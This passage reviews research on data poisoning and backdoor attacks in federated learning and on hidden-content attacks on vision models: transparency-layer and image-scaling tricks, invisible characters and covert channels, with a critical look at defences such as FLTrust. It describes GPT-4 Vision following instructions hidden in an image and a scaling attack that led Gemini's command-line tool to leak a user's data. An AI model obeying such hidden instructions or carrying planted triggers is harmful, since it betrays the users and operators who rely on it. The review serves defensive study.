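The experiments used the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the paper's title refers to the Internet of Things. Ten clients held equal random shares of the images. One was malicious, and the server picked five clients per round. As in model replacement, the attacker waited until the model had nearly converged. The attack succeeded on all ten target images tested, and accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 95%. Poisoning 1% of the malicious client's data was enough, but the attack took 800 rounds, compared with 100 when the client poisoned all its data.

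The attack is also a hybrid, because the malicious client adds a penalty to its training objective that keeps its model close to the global one.

The evidence that the changes are invisible is contradictory. Yang and colleagues measured image similarity in two standard ways: peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when pixel errors are smaller, and structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Their abstract gives an average PSNR above 60 decibels and an SSIM of about 0.93. A PSNR of 60 means a typical error of a quarter of one brightness level, which is very small for an attack that may change pixels by 16 levels. The results section instead lists 0.7 and 0.6 for the poisoned images.

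The claim that the attack gets past Krum and three other robust rules is also doubtful, because the numbers of rounds and the success rates reported for those rules are identical to those for the plain average.

### Medical images and vehicle messages

*Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification* (Kumar, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) presents FL-AGMA, an attack that aims to lower overall accuracy with as little visible change as possible. It uses attention maps to find the parts of an image that matter most to the model and alters only those parts. A measure called the image distortion degree limits the total alteration, and a feedback mechanism adjusts the attack's strength to keep the changes hard to see.

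Kumar and colleagues tested FL-AGMA on chest X-rays, microscope images of lymph-node tissue and pictures of skin lesions. They report 44.49% lower test accuracy with a distortion budget of 24%, and changes to the images that were less visible than those made by the attacks they compared it with. A server operator with a few labelled scans would probably notice such a large loss of accuracy, but might not know which hospital had caused it.

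An attacker can make larger changes to tables of numbers without anyone noticing. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify safety messages between vehicles as benign or malicious. The messages contain values such as position and speed. The attacker takes 10% of the benign messages on a compromised vehicle and replaces their most informative values with ones higher than those in at least 99% of malicious messages. The altered messages are still labeled "benign", so the model learns to treat these extreme values as harmless.

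The attacker later writes the same values into malicious messages. These values work much like a trigger, though Sagduyu and colleagues don't call them one, because the attack depends on altering the messages that the model receives after training. The attack's success rate rose with the number of compromised vehicles, while clean accuracy stayed nearly constant.

As a defence, each vehicle checks its own benign messages before training. It gives a message a higher suspicion score in any of these cases:

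- its values are closer to the average malicious message than to the average benign one;
- several of its values are extreme even for malicious messages;
- many of its 11 nearest neighbours have the label "malicious";
- the model makes a large error on it when the label is "benign";
- the dataset contains many near-copies of it.

The vehicle relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious and can delete others. This kept the attack's success rate low without reducing clean accuracy. The last sign works for this attack because it writes identical values into many messages, but an attacker could avoid detection by that sign by varying the values. The check also needs access to the data. It can protect an honest vehicle from an outsider, but a malicious owner could skip it.

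Sagduyu and colleagues also ask when the defence is worth using. Let r_A and r_D be the attack's success rates without and with the defence, and c_A and c_D the costs of attacking and defending, in the same units. If attacking is worthwhile only when nobody defends, and the defence costs less than the harm it prevents, neither side has a best fixed choice. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks with probability c_D/(r_A − r_D), and the defender defends with probability (r_A − c_A)/(r_A − r_D). With the invented values r_A = 0.8, r_D = 0.1, c_A = 0.3 and c_D = 0.14, these probabilities are 20% and 71%. Halving the cost of the defence would halve the frequency of attacks, because defending would become worthwhile at a lower attack rate.

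### Changing the explanation but not the answer

An attacker may also want the model to keep giving the right answers but appear to reach them for the wrong reasons. Auditors often use Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. For a fire detector, the map should highlight the flames. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy is Not Enough* that malicious clients could shift these maps by changing only the colours of their training images.

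For each image, the malicious client tries a range of changes to hue, colour balance, brightness and contrast. It discards any that alter the model's answer, then keeps the one that changes the heat map most. The client trains on the altered images with their original labels and doesn't tamper with its update.

Riya and colleagues tested this on four image datasets. They report malicious clients as a share of all clients. The table shows results for two of the datasets after 50 rounds, and its last two columns compare heat maps from the poisoned and clean models.

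| Dataset | Malicious clients | Answers unchanged | Heat-map similarity (SSIM) | Overlap of the most important pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 98.7% | 0.63 | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 98.1% | 0.39 | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 98.6% | 0.32 | 35.5% |
| Fire detection | 10% | 94.9% | 0.65 | 70.9% |
| Fire detection | 30% | 95.1% | 0.43 | 49.8% |
| Fire detection | 50% | 95.6% | 0.35 | 41.3% |

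The third column measures consistency, not accuracy. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model got only 70.2% of images right.

The attack-free similarity is exactly 1 in every test, which suggests that Riya and colleagues compared the clean model with itself rather than with a second honestly trained model. Two honestly trained models can produce different heat maps, so some of the drift may not come from the attack. Still, the drift mostly grew with the share of malicious clients, as expected if the attack causes much of it.

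Riya and colleagues measured the colour changes with CIEDE2000, a scale of perceived colour difference on which people can just notice a difference of about 1. Most of the altered images scored below 8, so someone comparing an altered image with the original could often see the change. Without the original, a viewer might blame the camera or the lighting. The researchers accept visible changes because the server never receives the images.

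Robust aggregation helped only partly. In one test, the overlap of the most important pixels was 41.3% with the plain average and 57.7% to 59.0% with the trimmed mean, the median and FLTrust. Riya and colleagues suggest that the server could monitor heat maps on its own images from round to round, but they did not test this. It would require a baseline for how much the maps normally change during training without an attack.

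### Changing inputs and labels together

In *PoiCGAN* (2026), Liu, Lv and colleagues argue that an attack that changes only the inputs or only the labels is either weak or easy to detect. They say that small input changes under correct labels give the model too little to learn from, while larger ones make the malicious client's model look abnormal. Flipped labels provide a strong signal, they add, but also make that model behave conspicuously. Their attack therefore generates new images to go with the wrong labels.

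This attack adapts a conditional generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. A generator makes images for a requested label, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real images with that label. In the doodle task, the attacker would show the discriminator real circles labelled "donut" as genuine examples. The generator would then learn to draw circles when asked for donuts, so every image it made would be mislabelled. Other attacks, including VagueGAN, also use generated images.

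Liu and colleagues tested the PoiCGAN attack on pictures of steel defects, power-line faults and material textures. Eight of the 20 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients per round. From round 50 of 200, the malicious clients trained only on generated images. The attack success rate averaged 83.97%, which was 15.57 to 30.8 percentage points higher than the rates for the three comparison attacks. The abstract mistakenly gives 83.97% as the size of the improvement. Accuracy averaged 85.13%, 8.87 percentage points lower than without an attack.

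When the generator was trained too little, its images lacked the features of the source class and the attack was weak. Success also fell when the generator was trained too much, because its images closely resembled real source images and the method became ordinary label flipping. This drop supports the argument against changing labels alone. However, the comparison included one label-flipping attack and two model-poisoning attacks but no clean-label attack, so it did not test the claim that changing inputs alone is too weak.

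To measure stealth, Liu and colleagues reduced each client's model to two numbers and calculated the distance between the centres of the honest and malicious groups. On the power-line pictures, this distance was less than a fifth of the distance for any other attack. The measure doesn't include how spread out each group is, so a detector might still separate two groups that are compact but close together.

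PoiCGAN was tested against three defences, each on a different dataset. It succeeded 56.5% of the time against FLAME, 75% against Krum and 70% against RLR, which adjusts the learning rate in response to suspicious updates. Label flipping succeeded 8.7%, 15% and 25% of the time in the same tests. The FLAME result matches 13 successes on 23 test images, so it is imprecise. Krum faced more attackers than its guarantee covers, since a typical round had four malicious clients out of ten and the rule needs at least 11 clients to handle four.

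### Are wrong labels easier to detect?

Surveys often describe clean-label attacks as stealthier than wrong-label attacks. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write that wrong-label poisoning is generally easier to detect because the mismatch between data and label is more apparent. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020) calls clean-label attacks "arguably stealthier", and *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) describes them as very difficult to detect. Classifications vary, and Sameera and colleagues class clean-label attacks as a form of label flipping.

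A feature-collision poison looks correctly labelled to someone who can open the files, as would a donut hidden beneath a transparency layer. Checking labels also requires knowing the subject. Liu and colleagues' images look like one kind of steel defect but carry the label of another, and a non-specialist could easily miss the mismatch.

The 2020 survey's definition also assumes that some process certifies each label, but a federated server normally cannot certify labels. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* therefore concludes that a malicious client does not need to make its poisoned data look natural.

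Wrong labels are not clearly easier to detect from the updates than clean-label poison. Suppose an altered picture of a circle has exactly the same features as the target picture of a donut. Training on the altered picture with the label "circle" then gives the same last-layer gradient as training on the donut with that label. A detector that examines only the last layer, such as LFighter, could not distinguish the two. The earlier layers' gradients would differ because the pixels differ. In practice, the amount of poison may matter more than its type, since an attacker who relabels a whole class changes the update more than one who alters a few pictures.

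A server can sometimes recover labels and rough images from an update, as Perifanis and Pavlidis did. In *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain that, for a single example, the gradient for the labelled class has the opposite sign from the others and is usually the largest. Once the server knows the label, it can adjust a made-up image until its gradient matches the client's. If the reconstruction were good enough, a flipped label would again look wrong, but a clean-label poison would not.

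But this would defeat the purpose of keeping the data private, and secure aggregation is designed to prevent it. Wei and colleagues also found that reconstruction works much worse late in training, which is when Yang and colleagues' attacker begins.

None of these studies tested the same detector on equal amounts of wrong-label and clean-label poison. Liu and colleagues' comparison with label flipping comes closest, but both attacks in it use wrong labels. It suggests that altering the inputs can help hide wrong labels from a server, but it does not show whether poison with correct labels is harder to detect.

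Detectors based on a model's internal features have also not been tested against feature collision in federated training. A nearest-neighbour check could work well in principle, because the attacked model's features would place the poisoned circle among the donuts. For flipped labels, Dey and Islam got better results with features from an outside model. Those features might do worse against feature collision, because the attacker fitted the poison to a different network and the outside model could still place the image among ordinary circles. Either check would have to run on the client, where the images are.

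## Demonstrations of content that models read and people do not see

In feature collision, a person and the network receive the same altered pixels, but the person doesn't notice the change. An image file with a transparency layer can instead show the person one picture and give the network another. Researchers have demonstrated this on many trained models but have done little testing of what a network learns when it is trained on such files.

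### How a transparency layer hides a picture

Some image formats, including PNG, store four numbers for each pixel: the amounts of red, green and blue, and an alpha value α, which runs from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). In a grey pixel the three colours are equal, so a single brightness c can stand for them, with 0 for black and 1 for white. An image viewer places the picture on a background of brightness b and displays

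v = α · c + (1 − α) · b

Most image networks accept only the three colour values, and the software that prepares pictures for them often drops α and passes on c. If c is 0.2, α is 0.5 and the background is white, an image viewer displays 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. A person therefore sees a fairly light grey, while the network receives 0.2, a dark grey.

On a white background, the displayed value exceeds the stored value by

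v − c = (1 − α)(1 − c)

Neither factor can be negative, so white can lighten the stored picture but never darken it. An attacker who has chosen both pictures can work out the transparency each pixel needs:

α = (1 − v) / (1 − c)

α is at most 1 only if c is no greater than v, so the hidden picture must be at least as dark as the visible one at every pixel. Where it is lighter, α would have to exceed 1, which the file cannot store, so the hidden picture shows through.

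Suppose the doodles are black lines on white. A donut is drawn as a circle with a smaller ring inside it, so the attacker can make the inner ring fully transparent. Against a white background, a person then sees a circle, but a network that ignores α still receives a donut. The attacker cannot make a person see a donut when the network receives a circle, because no transparency setting can make a black ring appear where the stored picture is white.

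Unrelated photographs rarely fit together this well, so attackers reduce the photographs' contrast. *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, NDSS security conference, 2025) compresses the hidden picture's brightness into the range 0 to 0.2 and the visible picture's into 0.2 to 1. The network therefore receives a very dark picture. The paper's pseudocode swaps the two ranges, which would make the attack fail on a white background.

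The same α applies to red, green and blue, so transparency can make a red pixel paler but cannot turn it blue. The attack therefore works only on grey pictures, such as X-rays, and on grey parts of colour pictures, such as the numerals on a speed-limit sign.

The viewer's background colour also affects whether people can see the hidden image. Preview, the standard viewer on Apple's computers, uses a grey of about 0.59. If an area displays as 0.6 on white, Preview shows the parts with hidden values of 0 and 0.2 as 0.35 and 0.39, which are hard to tell apart, but it shows a part with a hidden value of 0.5 as 0.52. Xia and Chen hid a dog behind a cat and found that the dog's silhouette was visible in Preview when its brightness ranged up to 0.5, but not when it stopped at 0.2.

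A black background can only darken the stored picture, so the hidden picture must be lighter than the one people see. Anyone who compares the file on white and on black can uncover the hidden picture, because the two displayed values differ by exactly 1 − α at every pixel.

### Tests on finished models

In nearly all the transparency experiments, researchers gave an altered file to a model that had already been trained. In *Transparency Attacks*, McKee and Noever (2024) tested 16 models, including GPT-4 Vision, the object detector YOLOv5 and the image generator Midjourney. They adjusted α step by step until the displayed picture was close to the one they wanted people to see, but the models responded to the hidden picture. In one example, a person would see an aeroplane but the caption described a pram.

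Some of the results were weak. When a baseball field covered a mushroom cloud, YOLOv5's top answer was "volcano", with only 6% confidence. McKee and Noever also acknowledge that the attack often needs manual tuning and has a low success rate when the viewer's background is not light.

A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Language and Vision-Based AI Systems* (Noever and McKee, 2024), added versions for dark backgrounds and extended the attack to Google's Gemini. GPT-4 Vision described a falling share price when the visible chart showed a rising one, and it followed instructions written in a hidden picture. But hidden pictures could be too dark for the model to read. When a harmless luggage scan covered one that contained a revolver, GPT-4 Vision could not make out any items, and it recognised the revolver only in the unaltered scan.

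AlphaDog is the broadest survey. Xia and Chen read the source code of 80 open-source vision models and tested 20 commercial services. Of the 100 systems, 98 dropped the transparency channel (α). The other two, Google's Bard and Cloud Vision, placed the picture on a black or white background. They report that the attack worked with their 6,500 altered images every time the system accepted the file format. All the systems accepted PNG, while support for other formats varied.

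The 100% result reflects the software more than the models, because once the software has dropped α, the model receives a plain copy of the hidden picture and only has to recognise it. The test of file formats on the commercial services also used only one pair of pictures, a cat and a dog.

To check whether people would notice the changes, Xia and Chen showed altered images to 20 participants, aged 18 to 45, recruited at a university. All of them identified the visible picture, and none reported anything odd. But the sample is small: even if 14% of people would notice something, a group of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time. For grey backgrounds, the researchers calculated mean squared errors and found them to be below 0.08. That limit allows a typical brightness error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the picture could look clearly darker even if the hidden object stayed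 invisible.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Yi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapted the attack to video. Most video players use a black background, so the hidden video has to be the brighter one. In tests on ten pairs of street scenes, the objects that five detectors found always matched the hidden scene better than the visible one. Yi and colleagues also altered 6,660 videos for Open-VCLIP, a model that sorts videos into classes. The model's first choice was the hidden video's class for 71.56% of them and the visible video's class for 0.06%. The paper's text puts the first figure above 90%, but that is how often the hidden class was among the model's top five choices. MP4 and several other common video formats discard transparency, which limits where an attacker can use the method.

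### What a network learns from hidden pictures

McKee and Noever ran the only transparency experiment that involved training a network. They gave MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, two classes of aeroplane pictures that looked the same to the human eye. The files in the second class also had a mushroom cloud in their colour values. The network separated the two classes with 100% accuracy.

This confirms that hidden content can affect training, but the task was easy. In the published pseudocode, every altered file stores the same background picture, so the network probably only had to tell aeroplanes from one repeated mushroom cloud. The result also doesn't measure the harm to a later user. To measure that, the researchers would have had to label the altered files as ordinary aeroplanes and test the trained network on normal photographs of aeroplanes and mushroom clouds. Xia and Chen list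 data poisoning as a use for AlphaDog, but they didn't train a model on its images.

The effect on a shared model therefore has to be inferred. According to the gradient formulas given earlier, a hidden donut labelled "circle" should change the client's update much as label flipping does, so a detector such as LFighter might find it. As of December 2026, no published federated experiment appears to have tested this with transparency or any other hidden image content.

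If the attacker darkens the hidden donut, its features may differ from those of an ordinary one. The network could then learn to label dark donuts as circles and still classify normal donuts correctly. Software that stretches the contrast of each picture before training would reduce this difference and make the attack more effective.

The attack may also need more files than label flipping. Suppose a client has 100 circles and 100 donuts. Flipping 50 of the donut labels mislabels half of the donuts. If an outsider instead replaces 50 of the circle files with ones that display a circle but store a donut, the network receives 150 donuts, with only a third of them mislabelled. Mislabelling half would require replacing all 100 circle files.

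The labels also have to come from someone who looks at the displayed picture. If software assigns them from the stored colours, it will probably label the hidden donut "donut", and the attack will fail.

A server that tried to reconstruct the picture from an update might not recover the donut either. The method Perifanis and Pavlidis used tends to produce a typical drawing for the label, which here would be a circle.

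### When hiding helps an attacker

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, distinguish attackers who carry out the training themselves from insiders who can only supply data. Only the insiders need to hide their changes to the training data, because colleagues may look through it.

A malicious federated client is in the first situation, so it can label ordinary donuts "circle". The network then trains on donuts with full contrast, and the attack works however the software treats α.

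Hiding the content is more useful when datasets are pooled or when an outsider sends files to an honest client. For example, a hospital might accept scans from other clinics and have its own staff label them. If the scans contained hidden content, the staff would see nothing wrong, and the hospital would unknowingly send a poisoned update.

### Checks on the files

Flattening the picture does not require retraining the models or changing their design, although Noever and McKee argue that a fix would require both. The software places the picture on a solid background, calculates the displayed colours and saves the result as an opaque picture, so the network still receives three colour values per pixel.

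The software must flatten the picture onto the same background that the labellers saw. Suppose it flattens onto black while the labellers' viewer uses white. A pixel with c = 1/3 and α = 0.6 then becomes 0.2 for the network and 0.6 for the labeller, the same gap as in the first example. Xia and Chen used this kind of mismatch to attack the two Google systems that did not drop α. It is safer to flatten each file when it arrives and use the opaque copy for both labelling and training.

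| Check | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flatten before labelling | Gives people and the network the same picture | Does not correct labels that people assigned earlier on another background |
| Reject any file with α below 1 | Keeps out both partly and fully transparent pixels | Also rejects harmless logos and cut-out pictures |
| Compare the displayed and stored versions | Finds the pixels where the two differ | Needs a rule for how much harmless difference to allow |
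| Compare their brightness histograms | Finds pairs with almost no brightness values in common | Can miss small hidden changes |

Rejecting only partial transparency is not enough, because the inner ring in the doodle example is fully transparent.

Xia and Chen's own histogram check counts how many pixels have each brightness in the stored picture, then does the same for the picture as displayed on each of 256 backgrounds, from black to white. It flags the file if the stored and displayed counts overlap by less than 5% for any background. It classified 1,000 ordinary PNG files and 1,000 attack images without an error.

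Xia and Chen argue that attackers cannot evade this check because more histogram overlap would make the hidden picture visible. This is plausible for two unrelated photographs that fill the frame, but not true in general. In the doodle example, the stored and displayed versions differ only in the inner ring, so their histograms overlap almost completely, yet the ring is still invisible against a white background. A grey road sign in a large colour photograph could also evade the check unless the detector examined each region separately.

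Only someone who holds the files can carry out these checks. The operator of a pooled dataset can check every contribution, and an honest client can check whatever it receives. A federated server can build flattening into the training software it distributes, which would protect honest clients that hadn't considered transparency. However, the server cannot stop a malicious client from changing that software, and such a client could use opaque images with wrong labels anyway.

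### Image scaling and invisible characters

Image-scaling attacks exploit a different preparation step. Networks usually take small pictures of a fixed size, so the software shrinks larger ones first. The simplest method copies one original pixel for each pixel of the small picture. Shrinking a picture from 256 × 256 to 32 × 32 pixels then uses only 1,024 of the 65,536 originals, or 1.6%. An attacker who changes just those pixels controls everything the network receives, while a person looking at the full-size picture sees mostly untouched pixels. For other methods, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to the source picture S that makes the shrunken result match a target T:

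minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

where ε is a small tolerance.

Unlike most of the transparency papers, Quiring and Rieck tested poisoned training directly. They used CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels and a network that took them at 32 × 32. The trigger was a black square in the lower-left corner. With the trigger in 5% of the training pictures, the backdoor worked almost every time, and hiding the square through scaling did not reduce its success. The backdoor still needed wrong labels, which someone checking the pictures could have noticed. Quiring and Rieck therefore also used scaling to hide a clean-label attack, which blends a faint copy of the target into correctly labelled pictures. All of these experiments used ordinary centralised training.

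An auditor can look for such changes by shrinking a picture, enlarging it again and comparing it with the original. Two detectors that worked this way missed the hidden triggers because the square took up too little of the picture. *Decamouflage* (2020) proposes another detector and argues that earlier preventive methods either did not work with existing scaling software or reduced image quality.

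A scaling attack depends on the scaling method and the network's input size, whereas a transparency attack needs only software that ignores α. But scaling attacks also work on colour pictures and in formats without a transparency layer. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes attacks on finished products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool. Instructions that were invisible at full size appeared when the image was shrunk, and the researchers used them to extract a user's data. According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, Trail of Bits recommends measures including limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the picture that the model will receive. The same preview would help people who label training data.

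Text can also carry hidden content, because the Unicode standard for digital text includes characters, such as the zero-width space, that most programs display as nothing. If the software that prepares text for a language model keeps these characters, the model receives them, and an attacker could use them as a backdoor trigger. A file check can reveal or delete them, but deleting all of them would damage some legitimate text, because Persian and several Indian scripts use zero-width characters to control how letters join.

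### The other meaning of "covert channel"

Research on federated learning also uses the term "covert channel" for secret messages that one client sends to another through the global model. A client can send these messages even if people can see everything in the training files.

*Covert Channel Attack to Federated Learning Systems* (Costa, Pinelli and colleagues, 2021) describes a sender that poisons only its own training data. The crafted examples change how the global model classifies a particular input, with a negligible effect on other participants. The receiver, another client, runs the model on that input and reads one bit from the classification.

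In *Covert Communication Based on the Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, Liang and Wang (2023) send far more data by changing the model's parameters directly, which makes this a model-poisoning attack. The two clients agree on certain parameters in advance. The sender pushes each one above zero to send a 1 and below zero to send a 0, and the receiver averages its value in the global model over 20 rounds. With 1,000 parameters, this gives a capacity of 10,000 bits in 200 rounds. Liang and Wang envision compromised software at an institution such as a hospital or bank using the shared model to leak data that federated training was supposed to keep inside the institution.

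## Experiments that run several attack types side by side

The experiments described so far used different datasets, networks and numbers of malicious clients, so a higher success rate in one does not mean its attack is stronger. A few studies have run two or more attacks on the same data. They cover wrong labels, triggers and altered inputs, but not hidden-channel manipulation.

### Flipped labels and triggers on the same ten clients

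In the doodle study, Perifanis and Pavlidis compared label flipping with a backdoor. They started with an image network that had already learned the ten classes from 40,000 pooled drawings and classified 97.5% of new ones correctly. They froze every layer except the last, so the clients trained only 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters. All ten clients took part in all 50 rounds. The researchers gave the clients drawings on which the network made large errors, so that there was something left to learn.

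The malicious clients either relabelled their circles as donuts or planted the backdoor with the white corner mark, and the server used the plain weighted average.

| Malicious clients | Circles relabelled | Flipping: ASR | Flipping: clean accuracy | Drawings marked | Backdoor: ASR | Backdoor: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6% | 97.6% | 0 | 0.4% | 97.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 31 (2.2%) | 0.6% | 97.6% | 242 (2.0%) | 0.7% | 97.6% |
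| 3 of 10 | 888 (64.3%) | 12.6% | 96.5% | 843 (6.8%) | 21.9% | 97.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 296 (21.4%) | 0.6% | 97.7% | 1,234 (10.0%) | 31.3% | 97.1% |
| All | 1,381 (100%) | 97.8% | 87.9% | 2,462 (20.0%) | 54.7% | 96.8% |

The number of malicious clients did not reliably predict the success of label flipping. Five malicious clients held half of all the training data but only 21.4% of the circles, and their attack had no effect. A group of three malicious clients held 64.3% of the circles and raised the success rate to 12.6%. When training changes only the last layer, averaging the clients' models is roughly like fitting one linear classifier to all their drawings. That classifier favours "donut" for circles only if most circles carry that label.

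The attack usually failed even when most circles were relabelled, whereas Tolpegin and colleagues' model recognised no dogs once 40% of the clients relabelled their dog images. The doodle network already classified circles well before the attack began, and the success rate was still rising slowly when training stopped. The network's original training set also included 403 of the 500 test circles, which may have made their classification harder to change. Circles made up a tenth of the test set, so misclassifying all of them could lower clean accuracy by at most ten points. It fell by 9.7 points when every client relabelled its circles.

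The backdoor's success rose steadily with the number of marked drawings. Clean accuracy ended at most 0.8 points lower than without an attack, though it was temporarily 1.8 points lower during training when all clients were malicious. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' pixel pattern had failed with poisoned data alone, but in the doodle study, malicious clients made up at least 30% of every round in the runs where the trigger worked. With all clients malicious, the backdoor took 38 rounds to reach a 50% success rate, while label flipping took six. The frozen layers probably explain much of this delay, because the last layer can use only whatever traces of the mark the existing features contain.

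The runs with three malicious clients allow the fairest comparison, since the two attacks changed similar numbers of drawings (888 and 843). The backdoor had the higher success rate and lowered accuracy less, by 0.3 points compared with 1.1 for flipping. But the success rates measure different things, because flipping affects ordinary circles with no further action by the attacker, while the backdoor affects nine classes but only when someone adds the mark to a new drawing.

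Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once, so it is unknown how much another random seed would change the results. The larger groups of malicious clients also did not contain all the clients from the smaller ones. Only one of the three clients in the 30% group was also in the 50% group. The fall in flipping success from 12.6% to 0.6% therefore reflects a change in which clients were malicious, not a weakening of the attack from adding attackers.

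### The same two attacks on pooled data

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) is a useful control because both attacks poisoned the same share of one central dataset. Khan and Abusaqer trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of them. One attack gave the chosen images random wrong labels. The other added a white 3 × 3 pixel square to the bottom-right corner and changed the label to class 0.

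At a 20% poisoning rate, random flips lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on digits from 90.1% to 83.0%. The backdoor left it at 89.8% and worked on 98.8% of marked test digits. Across all the models, datasets and poisoning rates, the backdoor succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.3 points. A random forest was the most resistant to random flips, losing at most 0.75 points of accuracy, yet the backdoor worked on it almost every time.

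The doodle backdoor reached only 54.7% when every client was malicious, although the attackers had again marked 20% of all the training drawings. There were no honest clients to dilute the attack, so a more likely reason for the gap is that Khan and Abusaqer's classifiers received the pixels directly, which made a white square in a normally black corner easy to learn. The doodle clients had to rely on features from a frozen network that had not been trained to detect such a mark.

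Random flips are the weakest form of label flipping, so this experiment probably exaggerates the difference between the two attack types. It also reports no success rate for the flips. Still, it supports the finding that clean accuracy is a much weaker sign of a trigger than of widespread wrong labels.

### How FLTrust weights the updates

Perifanis and Pavlidis repeated both attacks with FLTrust, the defence AntiFLipper's designers had used for comparison. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *FLTrust* because a server that only compares clients with one another cannot reliably tell which to trust. Their server gets an independent reference from a small set of clean examples, called the root set. Google, for instance, had employees type on Gboard to create such data.

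In each round, the server goes through these steps:

1. It trains its own copy of the global model on the root set, which produces a reference update g₀.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity cᵢ between g₀ and each client's update gᵢ.
3. It gives each client a trust score sᵢ = max(0, cᵢ), so a client whose update points away from the reference gets no weight.
4. It lengthens or shortens every client's update to the length of g₀.
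5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust.

The new global update is

g = Σᵢ sᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's reference update is (1, 0). An honest client sends (0.8, 0.6), one attacker sends (6, 8), and another sends (−5, 0). Their cosine similarities to the reference are 0.8, 0.6 and −1, so FLTrust gives them trust scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. It rescales (6, 8) to (0.6, 0.8), and the weighted average is about (0.71, 0.69). The plain mean would be (0.6, 2.87). FLTrust removes the second attacker's influence and greatly limits the first's, though the first attacker still has 43% of the weight.

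The server leaves the reference update out of the average and uses it only to judge the direction and length of the clients' updates, because the root set is small and may differ from the clients' data. When Cao and colleagues included the reference update in the average, in a test on digits divided unevenly among clients, an attack designed against FLTrust raised the error rate to 94%, compared with 6% for the normal version. A server that trained only on its 100 root examples had an error rate of 21% even without an attack.

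The original experiments also compared attack types on CIFAR-10, with 20 of 100 clients attacking. In one attack, these clients reversed the class numbering of their labels. In the other, they trained on pictures with a trigger and multiplied the resulting update by 100. This second attack is a hybrid, like model replacement.

| Rule | Error rate without an attack | Error rate under label flipping | Success of the scaled backdoor |
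|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16% | 21% | 100% |
| Krum | 54% | 56% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 27% | 96% |
| Median | 25% | 45% | 96% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 18% | 2% |

The attack's 100% success rate against plain averaging is misleading. The model's error rate on ordinary pictures was 90%, exactly what it would be if the model answered "bird" to every picture, since birds are a tenth of the test set. A model that did this would also give the attack a 100% success rate, so the attack may have ruined the model instead of planting a backdoor. With the trimmed mean and median, error rates under the same attack were only 22% and 25%, so the 96% success rate against them does indicate a working backdoor.

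Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on the unevenly divided digits with individual parts removed. Without the rule that sets negative scores to zero, the error rate was 28% with no attack and 90% under label flipping, compared with 5% in both cases for the complete method. Without the step that makes all updates the same length, label flipping did little harm, but the scaled backdoor, in which attackers enlarge their updates, raised the error rate to 94%.

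### FLTrust and the poisoned doodles

The doodle server already had clean drawings from the first stage of training, so it used 1,000 of them, 100 from each class, as its root set. The table shows the malicious clients' combined weight and the attack's success rate under each rule.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Weight, plain average | Weight, FLTrust | ASR, plain average | ASR, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
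| Label flipping | 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 19.0% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| Label flipping | All | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Backdoor | 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| Backdoor | 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| Backdoor | All | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust had no measurable effect on accuracy when there was no attack, and it added about 6% to the running time. It never excluded a client. Honest clients had average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43, compared with 0.16 to 0.29 for malicious ones. Most of a malicious client's drawings were still clean, so its update partly matched the server's.

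Lower weights explain only part of FLTrust's protection. Under the plain average, attackers with 34.3% of the weight achieved a backdoor success rate of 21.9%, while under FLTrust attackers with 26.6% achieved only 4.0%. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute the rest to FLTrust giving all updates equal length, which stops a poisoned update from contributing more than its share. The success rate under FLTrust was still rising slowly, from 3.0% at round 40 to 4.0% at round 50, so FLTrust may have delayed the backdoor instead of preventing it.

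When all the clients were malicious, FLTrust gave almost no protection. It divides by the sum of the trust scores, so only differences between clients' scores matter. If every client scores 0.25, the result is the same as if every client scored 1. Label flipping took nine rounds instead of six to pass a 50% success rate, and then succeeded just as often.

Cao and colleagues prove that FLTrust limits the distance between the trained model and the best possible one for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one training step per round, and client and root data from the same distribution. The doodle clients trained for a full pass through uneven data, so the proof doesn't cover that experiment. Even where the proof applies, an attack on one class could still succeed within that limit.

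The set-up also favoured the defence, because the root and test drawings came from the same collection and the attackers did not adapt to FLTrust. FLTrust did much worse in Rahman and colleagues' test on severely uneven data, where it was less accurate than the plain average. The doodle results show how well FLTrust can work with a representative root set and a network that already works, which many projects will not have.

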